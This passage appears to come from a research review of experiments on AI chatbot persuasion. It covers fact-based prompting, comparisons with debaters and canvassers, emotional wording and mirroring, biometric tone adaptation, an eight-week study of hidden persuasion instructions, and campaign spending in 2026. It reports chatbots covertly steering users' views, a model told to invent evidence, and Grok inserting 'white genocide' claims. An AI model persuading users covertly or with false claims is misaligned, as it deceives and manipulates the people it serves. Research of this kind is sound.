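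We can learn little about emotional tailoring from this result. Hackenburg and colleagues either instructed the model to "provide tailored responses" or just gave it facts about the person, and their instructions never mentioned tone. A model could have answered an angry explanation angrily, and the reward model could have scored such replies higher, but the researchers analyzed the conversations mainly for their factual claims. If the models did adjust their tone, the 0.43 points include both the benefit of doing so and the benefit of choosing different arguments.

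*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* kept the arguments more constant. It reported two American experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. Both compared the generic and customized messages described earlier with two kinds of six-turn conversation. GPT-4 either argued its case directly or conducted a motivational interview, a counseling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing.

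The researchers had another model summarize each text's core argument in one sentence. These summaries were much alike in all four conditions, although the full texts differed. The customized messages therefore seem to have presented roughly the same argument in a different way, which makes this experiment closer to a test of emotional tailoring than most experiments on personalization. However, the summaries omit supporting details, and the researchers meant to keep the tone constant.

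Neither customization nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The researchers estimate that their experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would usually have missed an advantage of 0.43 points. The two studies' results on customization are therefore consistent.

The American and British studies disagree about whether a conversation persuades more than a single message. In the British one, the Levers study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the American conversations lasted a few minutes at most and made the same core arguments as the single messages, while the British ones were longer and had room for more material.

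### Facts and psychological techniques

The Levers study also compared eight sets of instructions for persuading people. The basic set told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Another told it to lead with new facts, studies and expert opinions. Others had it tell stories, cite social norms, argue like a professional debater, or mix techniques as it saw fit. The last two were moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about a person's views and listens before trying to persuade them.

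Chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to use facts. These instructions added 2.29 points of persuasion over basic instructions that didn't say how to persuade (95 percent confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best instructions added 1.37 points, while instructions to use moral reframing or deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic ones.

The table puts the effect of personal information beside the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

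| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4o) | +2.94 |
| Reward model choosing an open-weight model's replies | +2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts instead of basic instructions | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 |
| Reward model choosing a commercial model's replies | +0.63 |
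| Personal information about the user | +0.43 |

A campaign with a limited budget would therefore gain more from changing one paragraph of instructions than from buying data on voters.

The poor result for moral reframing matters here because the technique is a form of matching, in which the model was supposed to find out which moral values a person held and then argue from them. It may have failed because moral reframing, like deep canvassing, begins with questions, which take up part of a short conversation. Motivational interviewing had a similar weakness in the American experiments, where GPT-4 offered no new information and worked with whatever people said. It was often the least persuasive of the four approaches and had no detectable effect on views about immigration. Human canvassers may do better with such techniques, since people may find an AI's sympathy less convincing.

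Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these differences to information density. They had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and on a sample its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers ($r = 0.87$). Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77. That estimate is imprecise (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.99) because it is based on averages for only eight sets of instructions.

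Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the models' total gain from personal information was equal to the gain from about one and a half extra claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

The most persuasive approach also discouraged emotion, since the fact-based instructions told models to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals". But these instructions changed both the number of facts and the use of emotion, so a conversation with as many facts and more emotion might have been more or less persuasive.

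### Whether the facts do the persuading

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the instructions caused the differences in persuasion. They didn't assign the number of claims separately. A model told to use facts also cites authorities, uses analogies and sounds confident, and any of these could make it more persuasive.

Hause Lin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of facts in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), which covers elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Talking with the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025).

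Lin and colleagues rated the conversations for 27 persuasive tactics and, in some conversations, forbade the chatbot to use facts. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author of both this paper and the Levers study, attributes both results to the many factual claims the models make for their side. Chen and colleagues point out that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general, and so exaggerate how much the facts matter.

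Chen and colleagues also have the strongest evidence against the information account. In experiments on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants, they gave newer models the same fact-based instructions that the Levers study used. Averaged over all the models, these instructions worked no better than asking the model to persuade. The next table shows results from the second experiment, in November 2025. Its figures are increases in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side, so they can't be compared directly with average movements on a 0-to-100 scale.

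| Model | Plain instructions | Instructions to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are uncertain. In the first experiment, which tested Grok 4 and an earlier Claude, the gains were less than 1 point and well within the margin of error. The evidence of a loss for OpenAI's models is stronger, because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the fact-based instructions in the first experiment (12.7 points compared with 17.1).

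The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Citing named sources and numbers had almost no relation to how much people changed their minds. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relation, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under plain instructions. People tended to change their minds less when the chatbot argued with them or hedged. But these tactics may partly be a response to whether the person is being persuaded, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest calling a representative once someone has come around, and to argue with people who won't budge.

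The two studies also measured different things. The Levers study counted claims, whereas these ratings recorded how prominent sources and numbers were. A chatbot can make a dozen factual claims without citing a source. Newer models may also supply plenty of facts without being asked, in which case telling them to do so would mainly make them neglect other tactics. Chen and colleagues don't report claim counts that would settle this. Their results do show that a campaign can't assume instructions that worked on one model will work on the next.

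### Against champion debaters and canvassers

Newer experiments compared AI with professional and competitive persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI followed the kind of fact-based instructions that had worked best in the Levers study.

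Ordinary people moved opinion 4.7 points more than a non-political chat did, canvassers 6.9, tournament winners 7.2, debaters 8.3 and the AI about 14. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practice against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect was 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement and was still 4.1 points below the AI's.

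The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The difference between them was then 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). In its normal form, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the AI's factual claims from 37 per conversation to about 12.

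This is better evidence about information than a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the fast or the slow AI. But length, speed and number of claims all fell together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of information. People rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned about 12 points less. They also felt 7 points less understood and enjoyed the conversation 6 points less, so the loss of warmth may explain some of the loss of persuasion. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

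If each claim added 0.30 points, as in the Levers study, the AI should have lost 7.5 points when it made 25 fewer claims. It lost only 4.2, so each additional claim probably adds less than the one before.

Based on these experiments, the amount of information chatbots provide is the most likely reason they persuade people, but nobody seems to have varied the number of claims while keeping length, speed and tone the same.

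The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This is some evidence that the weak results for moral reframing and deep canvassing weren't entirely due to AI using these techniques clumsily. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to stories when the facts weren't working.

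The AI was also better than canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give money. When each asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised about 15 pence more per person. It was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. People rated it higher than the canvassers at stirring their emotions, but also on all six other persuasive techniques they were asked about, so these ratings may largely reflect a good general impression of the AI.

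Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In the Levers study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The difference in donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when people received a new bonus. Participants were paid to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that hidden persuasion changed little in everyday use.

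### More claims and more errors

The Levers study also checked whether the claims were true. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers ($r = 0.84$). It rated 81 percent of all claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

Accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell in the same comparison, from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The reward model that made open-weight models 2.32 points more persuasive also lowered their accuracy by 2.22 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved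 people by 15.9 points. In those conversations the AI made an average of 22.5 claims, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

The errors are probably a side effect of producing so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1, to invent evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary fact-based instructions, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. Across all their conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

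False claims may persuade people about as well as true ones. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Checking each claim wouldn't fully solve the problem because, as Rand told AIhub, accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out.

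## Emotional wording, mirrored style and body signals in chatbots

The experiments on political chatbots varied facts, instructions and what the chatbot knew about the user, but never tone alone. Other researchers have varied emotion or style more directly, mostly outside party politics. In most of these experiments, people's feelings about the chatbot changed more readily than their opinions or behavior.

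### Emotional wording and bad arguments

A message can mislead even if all its claims are true, because its conclusion may not follow from them. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested whether emotional wording makes such errors, called fallacies, harder to notice. They started with 200 short arguments from teaching materials, 40 for each of five fallacies. A typical example is that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them, which mistakes popularity for proof.

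Four language models added emotion to the arguments in three ways. For imagery, they added a descriptive sentence, such as one about ferrets darting joyfully around a room. For storytelling, they added a personal anecdote. For loaded words, they changed the argument's wording, so that a shortened lifespan became a "heartbreakingly" shortened one. Three people read each of the 200 originals and 800 rewrites, chose which fallacy, if any, it contained, and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5.

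Readers judged about 91 percent of the originals to be fallacious, but only about 86 percent of the rewrites. They were also worse at identifying the type of fallacy in the rewrites. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when readers miss a fallacy or name the wrong one, was on average 14.5 percent lower than for the originals.

| Version | F1 score for identifying the fallacy | Convincingness compared with the originals (standard deviations) |
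|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | – |
| Imagery | 0.505 | +0.04 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.04 |
| Storytelling | 0.468 | +0.13 |

Emotional wording made the arguments only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average across the three methods, probably because it led few additional readers to miss the fallacy. People who saw no fallacy in an argument rated it about one standard deviation more convincing than people who saw one. If emotional wording leads 5 more readers in 100 to miss the fallacy, average convincingness should rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, close to the actual 0.04. This can't be the whole explanation, because loaded words hid the type of fallacy about as well as stories did but made the arguments slightly less convincing.

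The experiment may exaggerate how much emotion impairs people's judgment. In a preliminary test of eight models and four methods, rewriting changed the reasoning about 11 percent of the time. The researchers then kept the models and methods that did best, but if some rewrites no longer contained the original fallacy, readers who noticed it was gone were marked wrong. Because every original argument was fallacious, the results also can't show whether emotional wording made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones or just less willing to call an argument bad.

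The models often failed to convey the emotion the researchers requested, which makes it harder to tell which emotions matter. In the preliminary test, the emotion people saw in the text differed from the intended one 74 percent of the time. In the main study, the researchers therefore asked readers which emotion they felt most strongly, and about half the time readers said they felt none. Readers were worst at identifying fallacies when they felt fear (an F1 score of 0.28) or sadness (0.34), compared with 0.44 when they felt nothing and 0.53 when they felt enjoyment. They found arguments more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment, and less convincing when they felt anger or disgust.

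These are correlations, and the arguments' success or failure may have caused the emotions. Someone who accepts a bad argument that a food is poisonous will feel afraid, and someone who spots the flaw may get angry with the writer. In *Predicting Convincingness in Political Speech*, Verma, Marreddy and Mehler (2026) also linked positive emotion to convincingness in US presidential campaign speeches. However, they used language models to estimate convincingness, so their result doesn't show that the speeches changed any voter's mind.

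### Chatbots that ask for money

In two experiments at Delft University of Technology, a GPT-4o chatbot spent three minutes asking people in Britain or the European Union to support a fictional wildlife charity. The experiments measured how much of an imaginary €10 each person then chose to donate.

In the first experiment of *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) had 344 people talk to either an optimistic or a pessimistic chatbot. People trusted the optimistic one more, thought it more benevolent and competent, and felt closer to it. They gave an average of €5.42 after talking to the optimistic chatbot and €4.82 after the pessimistic one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

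That is weak evidence that tone doesn't affect giving. Donations varied so much that, by the rule of thumb given earlier, an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about €1.10. The effect on trust was about 0.3 standard deviations and the estimated effect on donations about 0.17, so the two results differ less than "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

Before the conversation, some participants also saw an AI-generated picture of a polar bear and two cubs, in either peaceful or alarming surroundings. People who saw no picture gave more and felt more empathy for the cause than those who saw the alarming one. The researchers report no such effect of the chatbot's tone on empathy.

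The second experiment showed more clearly that people can trust a chatbot less without giving less. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) gave each of 360 people one of eight chatbots, covering every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Donations did not differ significantly among the eight, but this time the pessimistic chatbots tended to raise more money than the optimistic ones, though the difference was only borderline significant. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them. They thought the rational chatbots more competent than the emotional ones, but did not give them significantly more. Empathy for the cause was about the same whichever chatbot people talked to.

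Each extra point of trust in the chatbot went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If these ratings determined donations, the pessimistic chatbots should have raised about €0.55 less per person, but they tended to raise more. Perhaps generous people also rate chatbots more highly, or perhaps pessimism encouraged giving in some other way that outweighed the loss of trust. The researchers suggest that people who feel bad may give to feel better, but they didn't test this.

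Optimism went with higher donations in one experiment and lower donations in the other. Neither difference was clear, so chance could explain the reversal. The chatbots differed in content as well as tone. In the second experiment, the pessimistic ones had instructions to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope, and the emotional ones told personal stories while the rational ones cited statistics. Some of the styles were also hard to recognize. In a separate check, fewer than a quarter of people who encountered an optimistic, submissive chatbot recognized it as submissive.

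### Chatbots that mirror their users

If people are more open to sources like themselves, a chatbot might persuade better by adopting its user's personality. An article in UX Magazine drew attention to three experiments from 2026 that tested part of this idea. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues had people chat freely with two versions of a chatbot and say how they felt about each.

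In the first experiment, 89 people chatted with two versions of GPT-4, one that wrote like an anxious person and one that wrote like a calm person. In the second, 97 people chatted with an extroverted version and an introverted one. Anxious people felt more affiliation with the anxious chatbot than other people did, and extroverts felt more with the extroverted one, though both correlations were modest (0.30 and 0.28). Calm people felt no special affiliation with the calm chatbot, nor did introverts with the introverted one. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calm and introversion are harder to convey in a short conversation.

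The third experiment was the strictest because the researchers registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance. One hundred people completed a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4.1 then imitated each person's Big Five profile in one conversation and the exact opposite profile in another. People felt more affiliation with the version that mirrored them ($d = 0.57$, a medium-sized effect), and 64 percent preferred it.

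Some of this preference may come from the chatbot's friendliness rather than its similarity to the user. For a friendly person, a chatbot with the opposite personality is unfriendly, and most people would like it less whatever their own personality. The mirroring chatbot wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones, and agreeable people preferred it more strongly. The first two experiments largely avoid this problem because everyone met the same two personalities.

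The affiliation score also partly measures whether people noticed the resemblance. Participants rated six statements, including "I felt that we are similar" and one that the chatbot was different from them. Someone who recognized her own style in the chatbot could score high without liking it much. The third experiment had no neutral version, so it shows a gap in affiliation between matched and mismatched styles but can't show whether mirroring works better than an ordinary pleasant style.

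More importantly for campaigns, the chatbots did not argue for any position, and the researchers did not measure people's opinions. Someone who likes a chatbot might be more willing to listen to its arguments, but could also enjoy the conversation without changing their view. The charity experiments give reason for caution, since the chatbots that people trusted more did not reliably raise more money. OneReach.ai, whose software the researchers used to build the chatbots, partly funded the work, and one of the researchers advises the company.

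UX Magazine concludes that telling people they are talking to an AI barely changes how they respond. The experiments can't support this, because all the participants knew they were talking to an AI. In *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, Dolan (2026) reports on another study in which people felt less connected when they knew their partner was a machine.

Chatbots can also mirror the social purpose of a message, such as sharing knowledge, offering support or pointing out similarity. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) used classifiers to identify such purposes in posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and in replies from humans and three older models. Human replies with the same purpose as the original post were more likely to change the poster's mind in some cases, such as when the post and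 reply both shared knowledge. For the three purposes named above, GPT-3.5 matched the posters even more often than the successful human replies did.

Crowdworkers then compared GPT-3.5's replies to 100 posts with human replies that had changed the posters' minds. In 83 percent of cases, they thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to do so. They may have been right, but they were guessing what would persuade someone else, and the human replies were known to have worked. They also agreed with GPT-3.5's replies more often, so they may have assumed the posters would too. The comparison also doesn't show that mirroring made GPT-3.5's replies appealing, because they differed from the human ones in many other ways. For example, almost all of GPT-3.5's replies expressed trust or understanding, often using the phrase in the paper's title.

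### Heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot could also adapt to signs that people don't choose to give. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued aloud with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes on subjects such as AI ethics and the cost of living, and the chatbot always took the opposite side.

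In two conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the measurements nor the instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout and did not learn until after the second conversation that the chatbot could use their signals.

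Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't, a difference of 1.42 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over all four conversations, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of the 47 conversations with measurements (53 percent) and 12 of the 46 without (26 percent). The researchers left out three conversations in which the participant had started out neutral.

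This is the clearest exception to the pattern in the other studies, because opinions moved as well as ratings. But the average extra movement was 0.57 on a seven-point scale, or 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the Levers study, an entire political conversation moved people 8.5 points, and giving the chatbot personal information added only 0.43. It would be surprising if a few measurements added more than a whole conversation did, even if people hold everyday opinions less firmly than political ones. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1 to 18 points. With only 24 participants, mostly from a university, a few unusually persuadable people could make a large difference. Each person also argued about a different subject in each conversation, and some subjects may have been easier to argue than others.

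Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that the chatbot read people's emotions correctly. A heart may beat faster from anger, excitement or the effort of speaking, and Wei and colleagues describe the measurements as ambiguous. They didn't check the chatbot's guesses against what people felt.

In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion 99.6 percent of the time when the chatbot had both measurements and instructions, but only 15 percent of the time when it had the instructions alone. So the measurements changed the replies, but false measurements might have changed them just as much. A better test would give the chatbot the same instructions with either the user's own signals or someone else's. If both versions persuaded equally well, reading the user's emotions would have contributed nothing to persuasion.

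The instructions and measurements may simply have made the chatbot more assertive. On average, 68 percent of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark with the measurements, compared with 92 percent without them. If people found statements more persuasive than questions, the chatbot could have gained its advantage without understanding anyone's emotions.

After participants learned about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to a statistically insignificant 0.33. The sudden drop is consistent with the news making people wary, but the measurements still seemed to move opinions about as much as before. Everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, because people can't go back to not knowing, so the drop could also come from the novelty wearing off or from the choice of topics in later conversations. Separating these explanations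 would require telling a randomly chosen half of the participants at the start.

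## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in an ordinary chatbot

In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. That was easy to notice, but a company could also instruct its chatbot to favor one side more subtly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, released in November 2026, reports an experiment on how much such an instruction would change people's minds. It is better evidence about persuasion at scale than the one-off conversations described earlier, because the participants chose what to talk about.

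### One or two sentences at a time

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice conversations and a phone app. They emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and about 4,400 signed up. For four weeks, they used the chatbot for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, which gave the participants time to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into groups.

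For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot argued for the policy with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. When a conversation touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or automation, it could add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fit naturally. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. Everyone could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations, on any subject.

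The researchers expected basic income to be an easy case for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it bears on many ordinary questions about money and work.

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat inside the survey, and answered the questions again. During the chat, a chatbot openly argued against the views of some people whose everyday chatbot had no hidden instruction. Everyone else chatted about autumn. The table compares hidden and open persuasion, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses. In the yes-or-no figures, support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in favor.

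| Effect measured in | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a 100-point scale | about 1 | about 12 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no question | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The hidden persuasion probably had some effect, but the evidence is weak. The researchers count the result as statistically significant because the test they had registered looked only for movement toward the chatbot's side. A test for movement in either direction would be borderline. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building.

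The open conversation worked about as well as those in earlier chatbot experiments, so these participants weren't unusually hard to persuade. The models were also capable of persuading people. In a separate test before the launch, a single conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the two models on the service.

### How much exposure explains

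After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only about a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, still only 60 percent had encountered a mention, and the subject came up in 3.4 percent of conversations.

If the instruction could affect people only through conversations that mentioned basic income, the average effect on those who had one was

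$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

Velez and colleagues calculate a slightly higher figure, 0.068, because they divide by 51 percent, the share of participants with whom the chatbot argued its assigned side. Sometimes the chatbot mentioned the policy but hedged, especially when it was supposed to argue against the policy.

Either way, low exposure explains only part of the difference. If the 60 percent had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.60, or about 0.22 standard deviations. The actual effect was about a sixth of that, so the message also had a weak effect on the people who received it.

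One reason is that the hidden persuasion was short. In a typical conversation where basic income came up, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark also leaves little room for the dozens of factual claims that chatbots make when they have a whole conversation to persuade someone.

The two effects were also measured at different times. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but someone might have read the hidden remarks weeks before the final survey. Among people who'd had a conversation suited to the subject within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those the chatbot reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure. By that estimate, the open conversation was two to three times as persuasive as recent hidden remarks, compared with ten times in the headline figures.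 The estimate is rough, because the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results and people's own behavior determined who was in the group. The researchers had planned a follow-up four weeks later, which would have shown how fast the open conversation's effect faded, but they dropped it because the hidden effect was so small.

They also tested whether people who gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them changed their minds more. They used conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the subject would arise for each person. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. The experiment would usually fail to detect a difference even if the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, because the two groups would then differ by only about 0.03 standard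 deviations, and the experiment could barely detect 0.034 in its whole sample.

In an earlier trial on the same service, people did discuss the subject, because the researchers paid them to talk about social media and mental health during the four introductory weeks. Some had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to stress the benefits of social media, and others had one that gave both sides. The first group's views of social media were 0.17 standard deviations more favorable than the second group's in that week's survey and 0.10 more favorable three weeks later. After about nine weeks the difference was 0.03, too small to detect. So hidden persuasion can work reasonably well if something else brings up the topic, though this effect didn't last.

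Few people bring up politics with a chatbot unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, six weeks before the midterms. On the researchers' own service, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent. A hidden instruction about abortion would have been relevant in far fewer conversations than one about basic income.

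A company could instruct its chatbot to raise a subject more often, but users might notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They didn't detectably use it less during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it.

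### Tone, supporters and messages that arrive uninvited

The experiment provides no direct evidence about emotional tailoring. The side the chatbot argued depended on the person's opinion, but the researchers didn't vary its emotional tone or match it to anyone's party. Only about one participant in six was a registered Republican, so comparing the parties would have been imprecise anyway.

Tailoring could add little in this setting. In the Levers study, personal information made chatbots about 5 percent more persuasive. That improvement would raise the hidden effect from 0.034 to about 0.036 standard deviations. Even a tone that doubled the effect of every remark would raise it only to 0.068, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale, because a better tone has no effect on people who never see the message. A matched tone might also let a chatbot raise politics more often before people got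 annoyed, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The chatbot also always argued against the person's existing view. Campaigns often write to people who already agree with them, to make them more committed or more likely to vote, and a message in a party's own tone seems better suited to that. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes three experiments by Robb Willer and colleagues in which AI-written messages had their strongest effects on people who already supported the policy. The chatbot might therefore have had a larger effect over the eight weeks if it had quietly encouraged people's existing views.

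The researchers expect even smaller effects on polarized issues and in prominent elections, where people hold firmer views. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train its model to persuade. Such training made some chatbots more effective in the Levers study.

The biggest difference from campaigning is who controls exposure. A chatbot can attempt persuasion only when a suitable conversation comes up, whereas a campaign decides when to send a text message or show an advertisement and can do so repeatedly, although the recipient still decides whether to pay attention.

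### Cheap messages and scarce attention

Two essays that argue against alarm about AI persuasion focus on attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is much harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly notes that participants in experiments have already agreed to a long, detailed conversation.

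Campaign texting is a useful test of this argument because the campaign starts the conversation. Typically a person writes the first text, and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the texting firm Vector Political says that 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. Those figures come from a company that sells the service, and Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7 percent of contacted voters replied.

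Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1.7 percent reply, and 15 percent of those who reply stay for a long exchange. That gives 255 long conversations. If these worked as well as the open conversation about basic income, which shifted 21 people in 100 on the yes-or-no question, the campaign would win over about 54 voters. With a reply rate of 10 percent, it would win over about 315. Both figures are probably too high, since most voters hold firmer views about candidates than about basic income, and some of those won over would change back before election day.

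A better emotional tone in the first text might raise the reply rate, which could matter more than making the later arguments more persuasive. Raising the rate from 1.7 to 3.4 percent would double the number of conversations. The tone-matching experiments measured opinions, ratings or donations among people who had already agreed to read the message, so they can't show whether a partisan tone gets more people to open a message.

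Cost is a stronger reason to expect AI to matter. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports estimates by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the price of reaching people, chatbots cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. In the first of the two experiments behind these estimates, with 5,150 people, a chatbot arguing for an immigration policy was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher, both immediately and five weeks later. But the researchers also found that traditional methods can currently reach more people, so a campaign can save money only on voters who are willing to talk to a chatbot.

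That is a modest discount, considering that the text itself costs almost nothing. Most of the money is spent getting people to engage, and using a model to write a thousand versions of a leaflet doesn't make it cheaper to get someone to read one.

Small effects can still decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues point out. If 300,000 of a million voters used the same chatbot, and its hidden instructions switched 1 percent of them from one candidate to the other, 3,000 people would change sides. The margin would change by 6,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. This estimate is probably too high, because the 1-point effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero and concerned an easier subject. Only the company running a popular chatbot could influence voters this way.

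### What happened in the 2026 midterms

By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted at least 164 American political ads made or enhanced with AI, and at least $80 million in spending on AI ads (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Rogelberg (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026) puts spending at $137 million by late October. After the election, Deck (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026) reported that the total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

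The money paid for showing advertisements made with AI. These aren't necessarily tailored, since a campaign can show one AI-generated video to everybody.

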